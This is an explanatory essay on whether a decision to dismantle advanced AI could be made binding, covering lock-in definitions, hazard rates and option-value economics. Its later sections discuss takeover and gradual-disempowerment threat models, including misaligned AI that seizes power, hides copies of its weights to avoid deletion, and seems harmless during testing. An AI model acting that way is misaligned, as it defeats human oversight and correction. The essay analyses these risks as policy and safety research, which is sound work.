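# Lock-in and irreversibility: could a decision to dismantle advanced AI be made binding?

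## What do lock-in, irreversibility and a binding decision mean?

Dismantling advanced AI would mean deleting or sealing the most capable AI models and removing the chips, factories and research programmes that could produce new ones. Advanced AI here means the frontier systems of 2026 and anything stronger, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, and superintelligence, which would be substantially better than humans at all intellectual tasks. People may one day decide that they are better off without such systems, but their successors may want the technology back, perhaps because they are at war, poorer than they had hoped, or less frightened than the generation that made the decision. The question is whether anyone could stop them, and for how long.

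No government has decided to dismantle advanced AI, but some legislators have begun to draft parts of such a decision. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in the US Congress that would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office lists among the department's duties to "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". The bill defines superintelligence broadly enough to include AI that only matches people across a wide range of tasks, which is closer to what most writers mean by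 AGI.

Most proposals stop well short of dismantlement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while people kept using existing models. The halt would end once developers knew how to proceed safely. A public statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025 also asks for a prohibition only until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in".

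### What there is to dismantle

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called model weights, and anyone who has the file and suitable chips can run the model. Training sets these numbers by running the model on enormous amounts of data and using an algorithm to adjust the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of calculations involved, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

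The biggest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*. The H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. A run of that size would take about 3,200 years on one H100, so developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips at once for weeks or months. Scher and colleagues would prohibit new runs above 10^24 FLOP (about 32 years on one H100) and require approval and monitoring for anything above 10^22 (about four months).

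Developers need large amounts of data, specialised labour and computing power, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Dismantling advanced AI would have to deal with both these inputs and what developers produce with them, which are not equally easy to get rid of.

Deleting a model's weights completely means finding every copy, including those on private machines. Deleting a file takes seconds, but copying one is also easy, and some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Anyone with a surviving copy could also use it to train new models through distillation, in which a "student" model is trained on the outputs of an existing "teacher". This costs far less than training a model from scratch.

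Chips are physical objects, so in principle they can be counted. Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and police locate existing chips, and would ban any concentration of more than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025), or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. The factories that make such chips are an even narrower target because they depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells these machines, and shipping each one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion article in Mint by researchers who favour a pause.

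Nobody can recall published methods once thousands of people have downloaded the papers, so the draft treaty restricts new research and leaves the existing literature alone. The last part is people, because much of what a good AI engineer knows is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by working together and cannot fully write down. A state cannot delete this knowledge, but it can forbid the work, and the skill then fades as the people who have it forget, retire and die without having trained anyone.

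### What counts as lock-in

Lock-in is fairly ordinary in studies of technology. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses the word for the processes that make particular choices difficult to reverse once established. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on the environmental risks of AI, distinguishes it from path dependence, which makes some later choices harder to make than others, whereas lock-in makes the alternatives effectively unavailable.

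Writers on the long-term future need a definition of lock-in that works over thousands or millions of years. The most influential comes from Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Their paper for Forethought, *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), argues that AGI could make some institutions last for millions of years. Under their definition, a feature of humanity's long-term future becomes locked in at a given time if there is notable uncertainty about its long-run outcome before that time, and only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability afterwards. Human extinction is one of their examples. In another, independent groups set out to colonise space in different directions, which makes global coordination permanently infeasible even if nobody intends that result.

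The philosopher Toby Ord gave a different definition in *The Precipice* (2020), by which lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". The two definitions disagree about cases where people could change something but never will. Suppose a council keeps one sealed copy of a powerful model and could switch it on at any time, but its members and all their successors are almost certain not to want to. The outcome is locked in under the definition used by Finnveden and his co-authors, because hardly any doubt remains about what will happen, but not under Ord's, because the council still has the power to change it. They avoid Ord's definition because it requires deciding whose options count, which gets awkward when a society contains beings whose designers made them averse to certain changes.

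The philosopher William MacAskill agrees with them in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He thinks powerful agents who could change society but don't are among the central cases that the concept of lock-in should cover. He calls the definition from Finnveden and colleagues the best he knows, but concedes that it draws no sharp line, because what counts as "notable" uncertainty or a "significant" reduction is a matter of judgement. They also admit that their definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision to freeze society in its present form from the settled view of a people who have thought for a long time and are still willing to reconsider.

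This definition is hard for a ban on advanced AI to meet, because the feature in question is whether advanced AI exists in the long run. If a ban has even odds of collapsing within seventy years, it hardly helps anyone predict whether advanced AI will exist in ten thousand years, so it has locked in nothing. It could still have a permanent effect. Even a ban that lasted fifty years could affect who eventually builds advanced AI, and with what precautions. MacAskill gives the example of a contest between the United States and China for global dominance after superintelligence, where who won could go on mattering even though the winner's system of government might later change beyond recognition.

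### Four ways to be irreversible

People use "irreversible" for at least four different conditions, and a decision to dismantle AI might meet one of them and fail the rest.

Some changes are physically impossible to undo. Deleting the last copy of a model's weights, for example, permanently destroys that exact model. But reactivation includes training a new model of equal ability as well as running the old one again, and training one remains physically possible as long as there are people, electricity and refined silicon. Dismantlement therefore cannot be irreversible in this sense, short of a catastrophe that ended industrial civilisation.

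Others are legally forbidden to undo. A prohibition changes what people may do and leaves what they can do as it was.

Cost can also make a decision hard to reverse. A state that had scrapped its chip factories could rebuild them, but the money and years required might deter it. This barrier is weaker than it looks, because it depends on who is paying and how badly they want the result. A government that finds hundreds of millions of dollars excessive in peacetime may think it cheap in a war. A barrier that holds at first may also be much lower a generation later, unless research stops too. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data keep raising what developers can get from a fixed amount of computing.

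Finally, a reversal may be merely unlikely. People can do it, legally and affordably, but they don't. Japan's experience with guns comes close to this. While the country was fairly isolated, it suppressed their use almost completely, but the arrival of a US fleet in 1853 gave the government reason to take them up again. Finnveden and colleagues cite the case as an example of outsiders destabilising a state. It also shows why calling a reversal "unlikely" can mislead, since the odds depended on isolation that the Japanese government did not control.

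Likelihood is nevertheless the most useful of these senses, because physical obstacles, laws and costs all matter to the extent that they make a reversal less probable. A demolished factory and a constitutional clause can then be compared by how unlikely each makes a reversal. This sense also makes irreversibility a matter of degree, a view that governments have also reached in their discussions of nuclear disarmament.

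### Binding in law and binding in effect

A decision binds in law when a rule obliges people to keep it, and in effect when they would find it hard to break whatever the rules said. Both are commitment devices, which are arrangements made now that either penalise a choice people might later be tempted to make, as law mostly does, or remove it, as demolition does.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office for the American bill, describes a permanent ban with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. These penalties apply to developers, but a later Congress could repeal the act like any other, so "permanent" here means that the statute has no expiry date.

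Under the "hardwired pause" that researchers writing in Mint propose, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would make only chips that can run approved ones, while the older stock was phased out. If every government then repealed its ban, nobody could train a new model until the chips had been redesigned and produced in quantity, so the restraint would outlast the law. The researchers think such a pause could hold for a decade or more. A country can also be bound by law alone, as when it has signed a treaty but is training a model in a hidden data centre.

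It also matters what the decision is meant to withstand. Finnveden and colleagues observe that an institution can be stable against some things and not others, and they think it plausibly good to have institutions that withstand everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. An AI ban of this kind would withstand cheats, coups and companies, but could be reversed if people changed their minds after careful thought. But any vote that lets a reflective electorate repeal the ban would also let a frightened one repeal it.

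### The hazard rate

Durability needs a common measure, and the simplest is the hazard rate: the chance that an arrangement ends in a given year, if it has lasted until then. Call it h. To last T years the arrangement has to get through every one of them, and it gets through each with probability 1 − h. If h stays the same throughout, the chance of surviving all T years is

(1 − h)^T

If an arrangement has a 1% chance of ending each year (its hazard rate), it has about a 37% chance of lasting a century (0.99^100). For a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, the hazard rate has to be about 0.01% a year.

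| Hazard rate per year | Chance of lasting 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically nil |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Political history gives little reason to expect the bottom row. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire, which lasted about a century. An arrangement with an average life of 12 years has a hazard rate of roughly 8% a year. The Reich would have needed a rate of about 0.07% a year to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years.

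Small risks also add up. Suppose a ban fails as soon as any one of twenty states abandons it, and each has an independent 0.05% chance of doing so in a given year. The ban then has a hazard rate of about 1% a year, so it will probably fail within a century, even though each individual state is unlikely to abandon it in that time.

A constant rate is a simplification. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution need not be perfectly stable at the start, because it can secure a few decades and use them to become more stable. This can work if the hazard rate falls fast enough. If the rate is 1% a year for the first fifty years, half that for the next fifty, and keeps halving every fifty years, the arrangement has about a 37% chance of never ending, the same as its chance of lasting one century at a constant 1%. For a ban on AI, the rate could just as well rise as computing gets cheaper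 and memories of the original danger fade. If it starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every twenty years, the ban has a 54% chance of lasting a century, compared with 90% at a constant 0.1%.

Nobody knows the hazard rate of a ban that has never existed, and this uncertainty raises the estimated chance that it would last. Suppose a ban is equally likely to be practically unbreakable or to carry a 2% risk of failing every year. The average risk is 1% a year, but the chance of the ban lasting a century is about 57%, compared with 37% if the annual risk were known to be 1%. About 50 of those 57 percentage points come from the possibility that the ban is practically unbreakable.

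## Why might a future dominated by AI be impossible to undo?

Most political orders have ended because foreign armies invaded, rulers died and their successors wanted something else, new technologies rewarded new ways of living, or soldiers and officials stopped obeying. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove nearly all of these causes, and that an institution run by AI could therefore last for millions of years.

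An institution could make a future dominated by AI impossible to undo only if it kept an exact record of its purpose, its staff kept serving that purpose, and nobody else was strong enough to stop them. The purpose could be almost anything. The three authors mention democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a religion, and whatever some group of people would have wanted. People could be unable to take power back from AI systems under any of these purposes, including those that sounded good at the start.

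### Keeping a record of the purpose

Founders have always had trouble telling later generations what they meant. Writing helped, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology has created. With AGI, founders could leave more than a text. They could spend years explaining to an AI system how a rule should apply in unusual cases, then store the system so that their successors could start a fresh copy whenever they needed a ruling. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them about the US Constitution, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret it.

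The stored mind is a file, and computers can protect files extremely well. Digital error correction means storing data with enough repetition that a machine can detect and repair damage. In the simplest version, the machine keeps several copies of each piece of data and, if they differ, uses the version that most of them share. Keeping copies in different places guards against fires and earthquakes. Suppose an institution keeps its file at ten sites, each with a 1% chance of destruction in any year, and replaces lost copies at the end of the year. The chance of losing all ten in the same year, and with them the file, is 1 in 10^20, or about one in 100 trillion over a million years.

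This calculation assumes the ten disasters are independent, which they would not be in a world war. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy a well-kept record.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) doubts that software's durability would do much to lock in values. He points out that software is already immortal, yet its values often change and it "consistently rots". Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, and their values change greatly too. But Hanson's examples are all things in use, which people keep altering as the world changes. An untouched file avoids this problem, though the AI systems that act on it might not.

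### Staff who do not drift

Value drift is an unintended change in goals. People's goals shift with hunger, age, disapproval from neighbours and new arguments. AI staff would not go hungry or grow old, but they would still have to learn about the world to be useful. Anything they learn might shift their goals a little if those goals are mixed in with the rest of what they know, as goals seem to be in human brains, but learning would not change goals that are stored separately.

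Nobody knows which kind AGI would be, so Finnveden and colleagues look for ways to keep an institution on course even if individual systems sometimes drift. An AI system with a routine job could return to a tested state every day, before experience changed it. For work that takes long experience, supervisors who had seen less could check the results and block anything catastrophic. Testers could look for signs of disloyalty by running copies through simulated emergencies and by using interpretability tools, which show what is going on inside a model. For the most important decisions, the institution could start many fresh copies of the original system, give them the evidence in different orders, and let them vote.

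The voting can be very powerful. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of reaching a verdict that the founders would have rejected, and the copies err independently. With three copies, the majority is wrong if exactly two err or all three do. If p is the chance that one copy errs, the chance of a wrong majority is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

which is about 0.03% when p is 1%. The same reasoning gives the other rows below. The last column assumes one vote a day for a million years, or about 365 million votes.

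| Copies voting | Chance of a wrong majority | Wrong verdicts expected in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 3.65 million |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 109,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 3,600 |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 4 |
| 15 | 1 in 1.7 trillion | 0.0002 |

But copies of one system are likely to make the same mistakes. If one case in a million involves an argument that fools every copy, the institution will get about 365 verdicts wrong in a million years, whether it consults fifteen copies or fifteen thousand. Presenting the evidence in different orders helps if the order misled them, but it doesn't correct a flaw in how they all reason. A single wrong verdict about whether to rewrite the institution's goals could be enough to defeat the founders' purpose.

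An institution that was frightened enough could refuse to consider anything dangerous. Finnveden and colleagues describe one that trains weak AI systems to recognise troublesome arguments so that stronger systems are never exposed to them. At the extreme, they describe one that halts philosophy and then technology altogether. Such an institution might be quite stable, but it would give up most of what a long future could offer, and it would need a filter that could detect a corrupting argument without being corrupted by it.

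A more hopeful objection is that careful thinkers might end up agreeing. If there are moral truths that anyone can find by reasoning, institutions with very different founders could converge on much the same behaviour. Finnveden and colleagues concede that their claim would then hold only for institutions that refused to pursue some philosophical questions. Convergence would make the choice of founders matter less, but it would not necessarily return power to people. An AI government that had reasoned its way to excellent values would still be in power, and might conclude that it should stay there.

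They are less certain of this part of their argument than of the rest. They know of no convincing reason why total stability should be impossible, but cannot show that they have found every source of drift.

### Holding on to power

An institution that never changes its mind can still lose a war, so the last part of the argument concerns an institution that is dominant, meaning it has uncontested military and economic power over the world, and that wants to stay dominant.

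Natural disasters would be the easier threat for an AI civilisation to survive. Toby Ord put the risk of natural events causing human extinction, or a collapse without recovery, at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have about a 37% chance of avoiding both for a million years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an AI civilisation should do better, because asteroids and supervolcanoes do most of their global damage by filling the sky with dust, which kills crops. Machines don't need crops and could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared.

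Human opponents would be harder to deal with, but they would lose their main source of power because rulers would no longer need them. Coups often succeed because the army joins in or stands aside, and an army of loyal AI systems would do neither. This probably matters more than AI rulers' ability to live indefinitely. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but the researcher Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

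A dominant institution could also watch everyone. Finnveden and colleagues note that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight Nvidia A100 chips, which together probably performed at least as many operations a second as a human brain. At that price, an AI guard for one person would cost about $88,000 a year, and guards for 8 billion people about $700 trillion, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 every decade. After twenty years at those rates, guarding everyone would cost between $8 billion and $19 trillion a year. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that such close surveillance would be necessary, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons that could threaten it and from leaving for parts of space that it did not control.

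New technology is harder to rule out as a threat. Printing helped Protestantism to spread, and farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a dominant institution could put enormous numbers of loyal AI systems to work on any invention, so only an extraordinary invention would let a powerless group overtake it. Eventually there might be nothing important left to invent. This is plausible, but nobody can list future inventions. Their main uncertainty is about cybersecurity, because a single hack could do more damage in a world with one centre of power than in a divided one. The institution could freeze technology to be safe, but if it did so too early it could never leave Earth, which the ageing Sun will eventually make uninhabitable.

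Hanson's main objection is to an earlier step in the argument, because he doubts that any one power would become dominant. He finds it easy to imagine many immortal beings competing with one another, as bacteria do. The only scenario he finds in MacAskill's book that could produce a single winner is an AI system very quickly becoming more capable than all of humanity combined, and Hanson has argued against that scenario for years. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth would probably meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so "forever" is the wrong word. Finnveden and colleagues also treat aliens as the most likely thing to disrupt a very long lock-in, but a lock-in of a billion years would still be permanent in practice for the people living under it.

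Holden Karnofsky has a related doubt about his series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. He named lock-in as one of the two weakest points in the case. He thinks technology could do away with ageing, natural shocks and the general disorder that limits what governments can control, but he sees much less reason to expect it to do away with attack from outside. Governments run by digital minds could still fight or threaten one another, and the world might go on changing as a result.

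MacAskill's first reply to this kind of worry is that a single country, company or alliance is reasonably likely to dominate the world in the decades after AGI. His second is that, if none does, defence might be so much easier than attack that each power could hold its own territory indefinitely and lock in its own arrangements.

Competition might not help people much even if it lasted. Karnofsky suggests that it could have a fairly predictable result, with the most ambitious, aggressive and hard-working digital beings taking over most of the galaxy. Hanson also expects competition to favour some values over others in the long run. Lasting competition is a good reason to doubt that founders can choose the future, but humans could still permanently lose control of it. AI systems could keep driving one another out of power without people ever replacing any of them.

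### What the argument does not claim

*AGI and Lock-in* is about what would be feasible, and its conditions are demanding. Someone must have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. A dominant institution would need to solve only a fairly easy version of this problem. It would need only human-level systems, its values would not have to match its founders' exactly, and it could use slow and expensive methods because it would have no competitors. It would also need to gain power, so the three authors imagine most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set it up.

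They do not claim that anyone will create an institution that they couldn't later change, and almost nobody might want to. They also do not claim that AGI would make such institutions possible straight away, since the right kind of AI might take longer to develop. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years if it were willing to stagnate. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that one could last a trillion years.

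One general reason to expect some kind of lock-in is that a small annual risk adds up. If a changeable society has a 0.1% chance each year of falling into an arrangement it can never leave, it has a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years, and the chance keeps rising towards certainty. This assumes that some arrangements are truly impossible to leave, which the rest of the argument is meant to establish. It also assumes that the annual chance doesn't shrink towards zero, as it might if people saw the danger and guarded against it.

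MacAskill adds that people in a locked-in society might sincerely approve of it. Rulers who could choose the preferences of the next generation, whether AI or human, could ensure this approval and would have no need to spy on their citizens. Individuals might also fix their own preferences, as when a religious zealot chooses to make their faith unshakeable. There could then be nobody left who wanted to undo the lock-in.

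### If AI takes power for itself

Failing to solve alignment would not prevent lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world if developers keep building more capable systems without solving alignment.

*The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* argues from four premises that humanity will be permanently disempowered, perhaps by going extinct. First, it is possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100. Second, if it is possible, someone will do it because of competition and poor coordination. Third, some of these powerful systems will be misaligned, because alignment is hard and many developers may be working on them. Fourth, the misaligned systems will try to take power from humanity, because doing so is useful for a wide range of misaligned goals.

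Each premise is plausible, but the argument needs all four. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. The third is probably the most disputed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend something like it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) paraphrases them as arguing that knowing what data a mind was trained on tells you little about what it will want in other situations. A system could therefore behave well throughout testing and still have goals that nobody intended.

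Removing a dominant AI system could be very difficult. Almost any long-term goal would give the system a reason to avoid deletion, since being deleted would usually prevent it from achieving that goal. People would have to find every copy of its weights while the system worked to hide them. They could instead cut the electricity or destroy the chips, but only while they still controlled the power stations and the armed forces. The best time to act would be early, but that is also when the system would have the strongest reason to seem harmless.

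If several developers had built powerful models and only some were misaligned, the aligned ones might help people find and stop the rest. This is less reassuring if the developers all use similar methods, because their models may then fail in similar ways.

It is less clear that the winners would be stable. A misaligned system building a more capable successor would face its own alignment problem, and might be no better at solving it than people were. AI systems could keep changing their goals, splitting into factions and fighting one another for a very long time. But unless one of the factions had some use for humans, this would not put humans back in charge, so their loss of power would be locked in even if nothing else was. MacAskill expects that an AI civilisation would probably keep growing after it had disempowered or killed humanity.

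### Coming to depend on it

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they could not function without people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives those people some influence even where they have no vote. Cultures that ruin their members tend not to last. As AI takes over more of the work and thinking, these institutions need people less, and people lose some of the influence that came from being needed.

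Voting and consumer choice could survive in form. Ministers might still sign the laws, but AI systems would advise on, draft and interpret them. Losing human influence in one area would make it harder to resist losing it in others, because money buys political influence, governments decide which industries are profitable, and culture affects what people think is worth defending. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss could become effectively irreversible without anyone having decided on it.

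Part of the reason is that people would lose tacit knowledge. Suppose a tax office hands its casework to AI and stops training people to do it. If 5% of the staff who know how to do the work leave each year, about 60% remain after ten years and 21% after thirty. In the first year, the office could switch the AI off with little more than a delay. After thirty years, it would have to train a new workforce with hardly anyone left to teach it, while still collecting taxes. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that institutions would not fund this kind of recovery because a current crisis would always seem more urgent.

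The problem is worse in defence, where the risk of switching AI off depends on whether other countries do the same. A state that gave up AI in its tax office would process refunds more slowly, but one that gave it up in its air defences while its rivals kept theirs might be conquered. Each government could therefore prefer a world without military AI and still refuse to be the first to give it up.

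*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed criticism of this picture, argues that even if people stop earning wages, some will still own companies, land and chips. Those owners would receive all income if AI systems were unpaid. If AI systems were paid, competition might push their wages down to the cost of running them, because it is easy to make more, and governments could tax any surplus at over 50%. People with money would still decide which cultural products sold, and the leaders of states and AI companies would still have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control. It is hard to see why a few dozen powerful people would compete so fiercely that they all ended up powerless.

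The critic therefore thinks that power is much more likely to end up with a small group of humans than with none. The critic roughly estimates that everyone losing power even though alignment has been solved is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a serious objection to the claim that all of humanity would be disempowered, but a weaker one to the claim that most people could never undo the result. A few dozen owners might be able to dismantle advanced AI, but they would have the least reason to do it, and the rest of the population could not pressure them by withholding labor, taxes or military service.

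A participant in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* asks why voters would tolerate disempowerment. If people were starving while the economy built gold statues in honour of AI gods, the participant argues, a politician who promised to stop building them should do well in elections. The critic similarly argues that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI to help them, whereas a sudden takeover might not.

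This is a good reason to expect some response, but time helps only if people act before it becomes too hard to do so. The critic also describes a scenario in which they don't. About twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs are competing, and hundreds of smaller firms are adapting their models into products. Slightly misaligned systems are profitable, so people use them and then adopt beliefs that justify using them. They decide that an AI system is entitled to spend resources on its own preferences, or that nobody should worry about what happens in twenty years. Most people choose AI systems that play down the danger. Those who insist on truthful ones launch fewer companies, and their share of the world's wealth shrinks. The critic found this scenario more convincing than expected, but still less plausible than a deliberate seizure of power. One weakness is that it requires the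 AI systems to stay slightly misaligned for years, even though millions of them could be working on alignment throughout.

The critic also questions whether handing over decisions is bad in itself. Humans are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI government might serve them better than they would serve themselves. If so, people might have little reason to undo the decision. But if they had misjudged the AI, they would no longer be able to correct the mistake.

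In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička thinks the gradual story leaves out conflict, because its feedback loops all make things worse and hardly anyone fights back. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm labourers attacked threshing machines. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to poison training data, and the Writers Guild of America has gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Workers displaced by AI are also often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

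Resistance is likely, but the historical examples offer little encouragement that it would work. Jedlička himself notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues expect future rebels to face security forces aided by AI, an obstacle the Luddites did not have.

His point about differences between countries may be more important. The United States, China and the European Union have different laws and labour markets, so they are unlikely to become dependent on AI at the same speed. A country that kept its human tax inspectors and doctors could show others that it is still possible to manage without AI. But it might be poorer and weaker than its neighbours, and give in to pressure to catch up.

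A society would find it easier to change the kind of AI it uses than to give up AI. Before the Civil War, American railways used more than twenty incompatible track gauges, and the Union's victory hastened the adoption of a single standard. This was a large and expensive change to an entrenched system, but the country kept its railways. Dismantling advanced AI would be more like removing the railways after towns had grown up along them.

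Many people would also oppose dismantling AI. Jedlička expects those who work for AI companies, supply them or run their infrastructure to form an "AI-loyalist" bloc with a great deal of money and political influence. People may also become attached to AI that keeps them company, helps raise their children or cares for elderly relatives. A government that wanted to switch AI off would then have to persuade voters to give up their jobs and, in some cases, AIs they regarded as friends.

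## Is it easier to reverse a decision against AI than a decision to build it?

A government that decides against advanced AI can change its mind the following year. If it builds an AI system capable of taking power, it may never be able to reverse that decision, because people might be unable to remove the system. This looks like a good reason to wait.

The same asymmetry is a problem for anyone who wants advanced AI to stay dismantled. A ban has to hold every year, because AI that takes power has to be built only once. If a ban has a 2% chance of failing each year, the chance that it fails is just over half within 35 years and about 64% within 50 years (1 − 0.98^50).

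This comparison is a little unfair to bans, because people can restore a failed ban as long as nobody has yet built an AI system that can stop them. If they restore it in time after three out of every four failures, the chance that AI has taken power within 50 years falls from 64% to about 22%. The comparison can also be unfair to building, since many AI systems will never take power. People might run advanced AI for decades and keep the ability to switch it off. But if they had a 2% chance of losing that ability each year, their chance of losing it within 50 years would also be 64%.

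### Option value

Economists developed a theory for this sort of decision in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a natural area that developers could use now, although nobody yet knew how much it would be worth if left alone. Preserving the area leaves both choices open, so preservation deserves extra credit if people may learn more before they choose again. This credit is a form of option value, the value of keeping a choice open.

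In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Claude Henry (1974) proved that planners make irreversible decisions too often if they replace uncertain benefits with their averages, because doing so ignores the chance to act on what they later find out. This is true even of planners who don't mind risk. His example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

Option value requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn, according to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis. It also shows that waiting is better than committing to preserve a forest forever if development might turn out to be the better use, because those who wait preserve the forest for now and can always go on preserving it. The theory is therefore an argument against a permanent ban on AI as well as against building it immediately.

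The original proofs covered only all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise in proportion to the amount invested. Later economists found apparent exceptions in more complicated cases. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) reexamines these exceptions and concludes that most were not real and that the other two were probably unimportant in practice. Whether to build a system that could take over the world is close to an all-or-nothing choice anyway.

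### When a ban is hard to lift

Suppose an advanced AI system has an 80% chance of being safe and worth 100, and a 20% chance of being dangerous and costing 400, compared with a world that never builds it. Building it now is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0

Alternatively, people could ban the system for a while and study the problem. Suppose this costs 10 and reveals whether the system is safe, and they build it only if it is. Waiting is then worth

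0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70

The advantage of waiting depends heavily on how likely the danger is. If the chance of danger were 2% instead of 20%, building now would be worth 90 and waiting only 88. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests that similarly found that option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary disagreements about what the forests were worth.

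Waiting is also worth 70 only if people can lift the ban once they know that the system is safe. They might not be able to. By then the ban may have its own officials and a generation of voters who are used to it, and temporary halts sometimes become permanent by default. If q is the chance that people can lift the ban when they want to, waiting is worth

80q − 10

This is better than building now only if q is above 0.125, or one in eight.

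| Chance of being able to lift the ban (q) | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
| 100% | 70 |
| 50% | 30 |
| 25% | 10 |
| 12.5% | 0 |
| 0% | −10 |

The case for waiting therefore gets weaker as the ban becomes more binding. Supporters of a permanent ban can't appeal to option value, because they would be giving up the option to build AI later.

They could reply that a ban that is easy to lift is also easy to lift by mistake. Let f be the chance that someone ends up building the system even though it is dangerous, because researchers missed the danger, a company cheated or a government lost patience. Waiting is then worth

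80q − 80f − 10

A ban's value depends on the gap between q and f. A loose ban that people lift 90% of the time if AI is safe, but that fails 50% of the time if AI is dangerous, is worth 22. A strict ban with figures of 30% and 2% is worth about 12. A ban that is equally likely to end whether AI is safe or dangerous is worth −10, however strict it is.

Strictness matters more if the danger is worse. If the harm from the dangerous system were 4,000 instead of 400, building now would be worth −720, so the alternative to waiting would be never to build. Even if people were certain to lift the ban when AI was safe, waiting would be better than never building only if f were below about 9%. Someone who doubts governments could be this reliable has a reason to prefer a permanent ban. But this assumes the permanent ban would never fail, and a ban that people cannot lift deliberately may still collapse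 in a war or a coup, when nobody is checking whether AI has become safe.

### What people learn by waiting

If people learn nothing during the ban, they will be no better at telling safe systems from dangerous ones when it ends, and they will have borne the losses from the delay for no gain. How much they learn depends on whether evidence emerges over time or only through using the systems. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people can learn about the risks over time, and find that society should adopt the technology gradually.

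Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that harms show up only when people use AI. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and has a 40% chance of also doing damage of 3 in each, and that people value the second period 10% less than the first. Adopting it fully loses 0.2 on average in the first period but reveals whether it is harmful. If people can then withdraw a harmful AI, they gain 0.54 on average in the second period, which more than makes up for the first. If they can't, the harmful case reduces that gain by 0.72 on average, leaving an overall loss. Gans finds that a limited rollout can sometimes be worthwhile even when AI can't be withdrawn.

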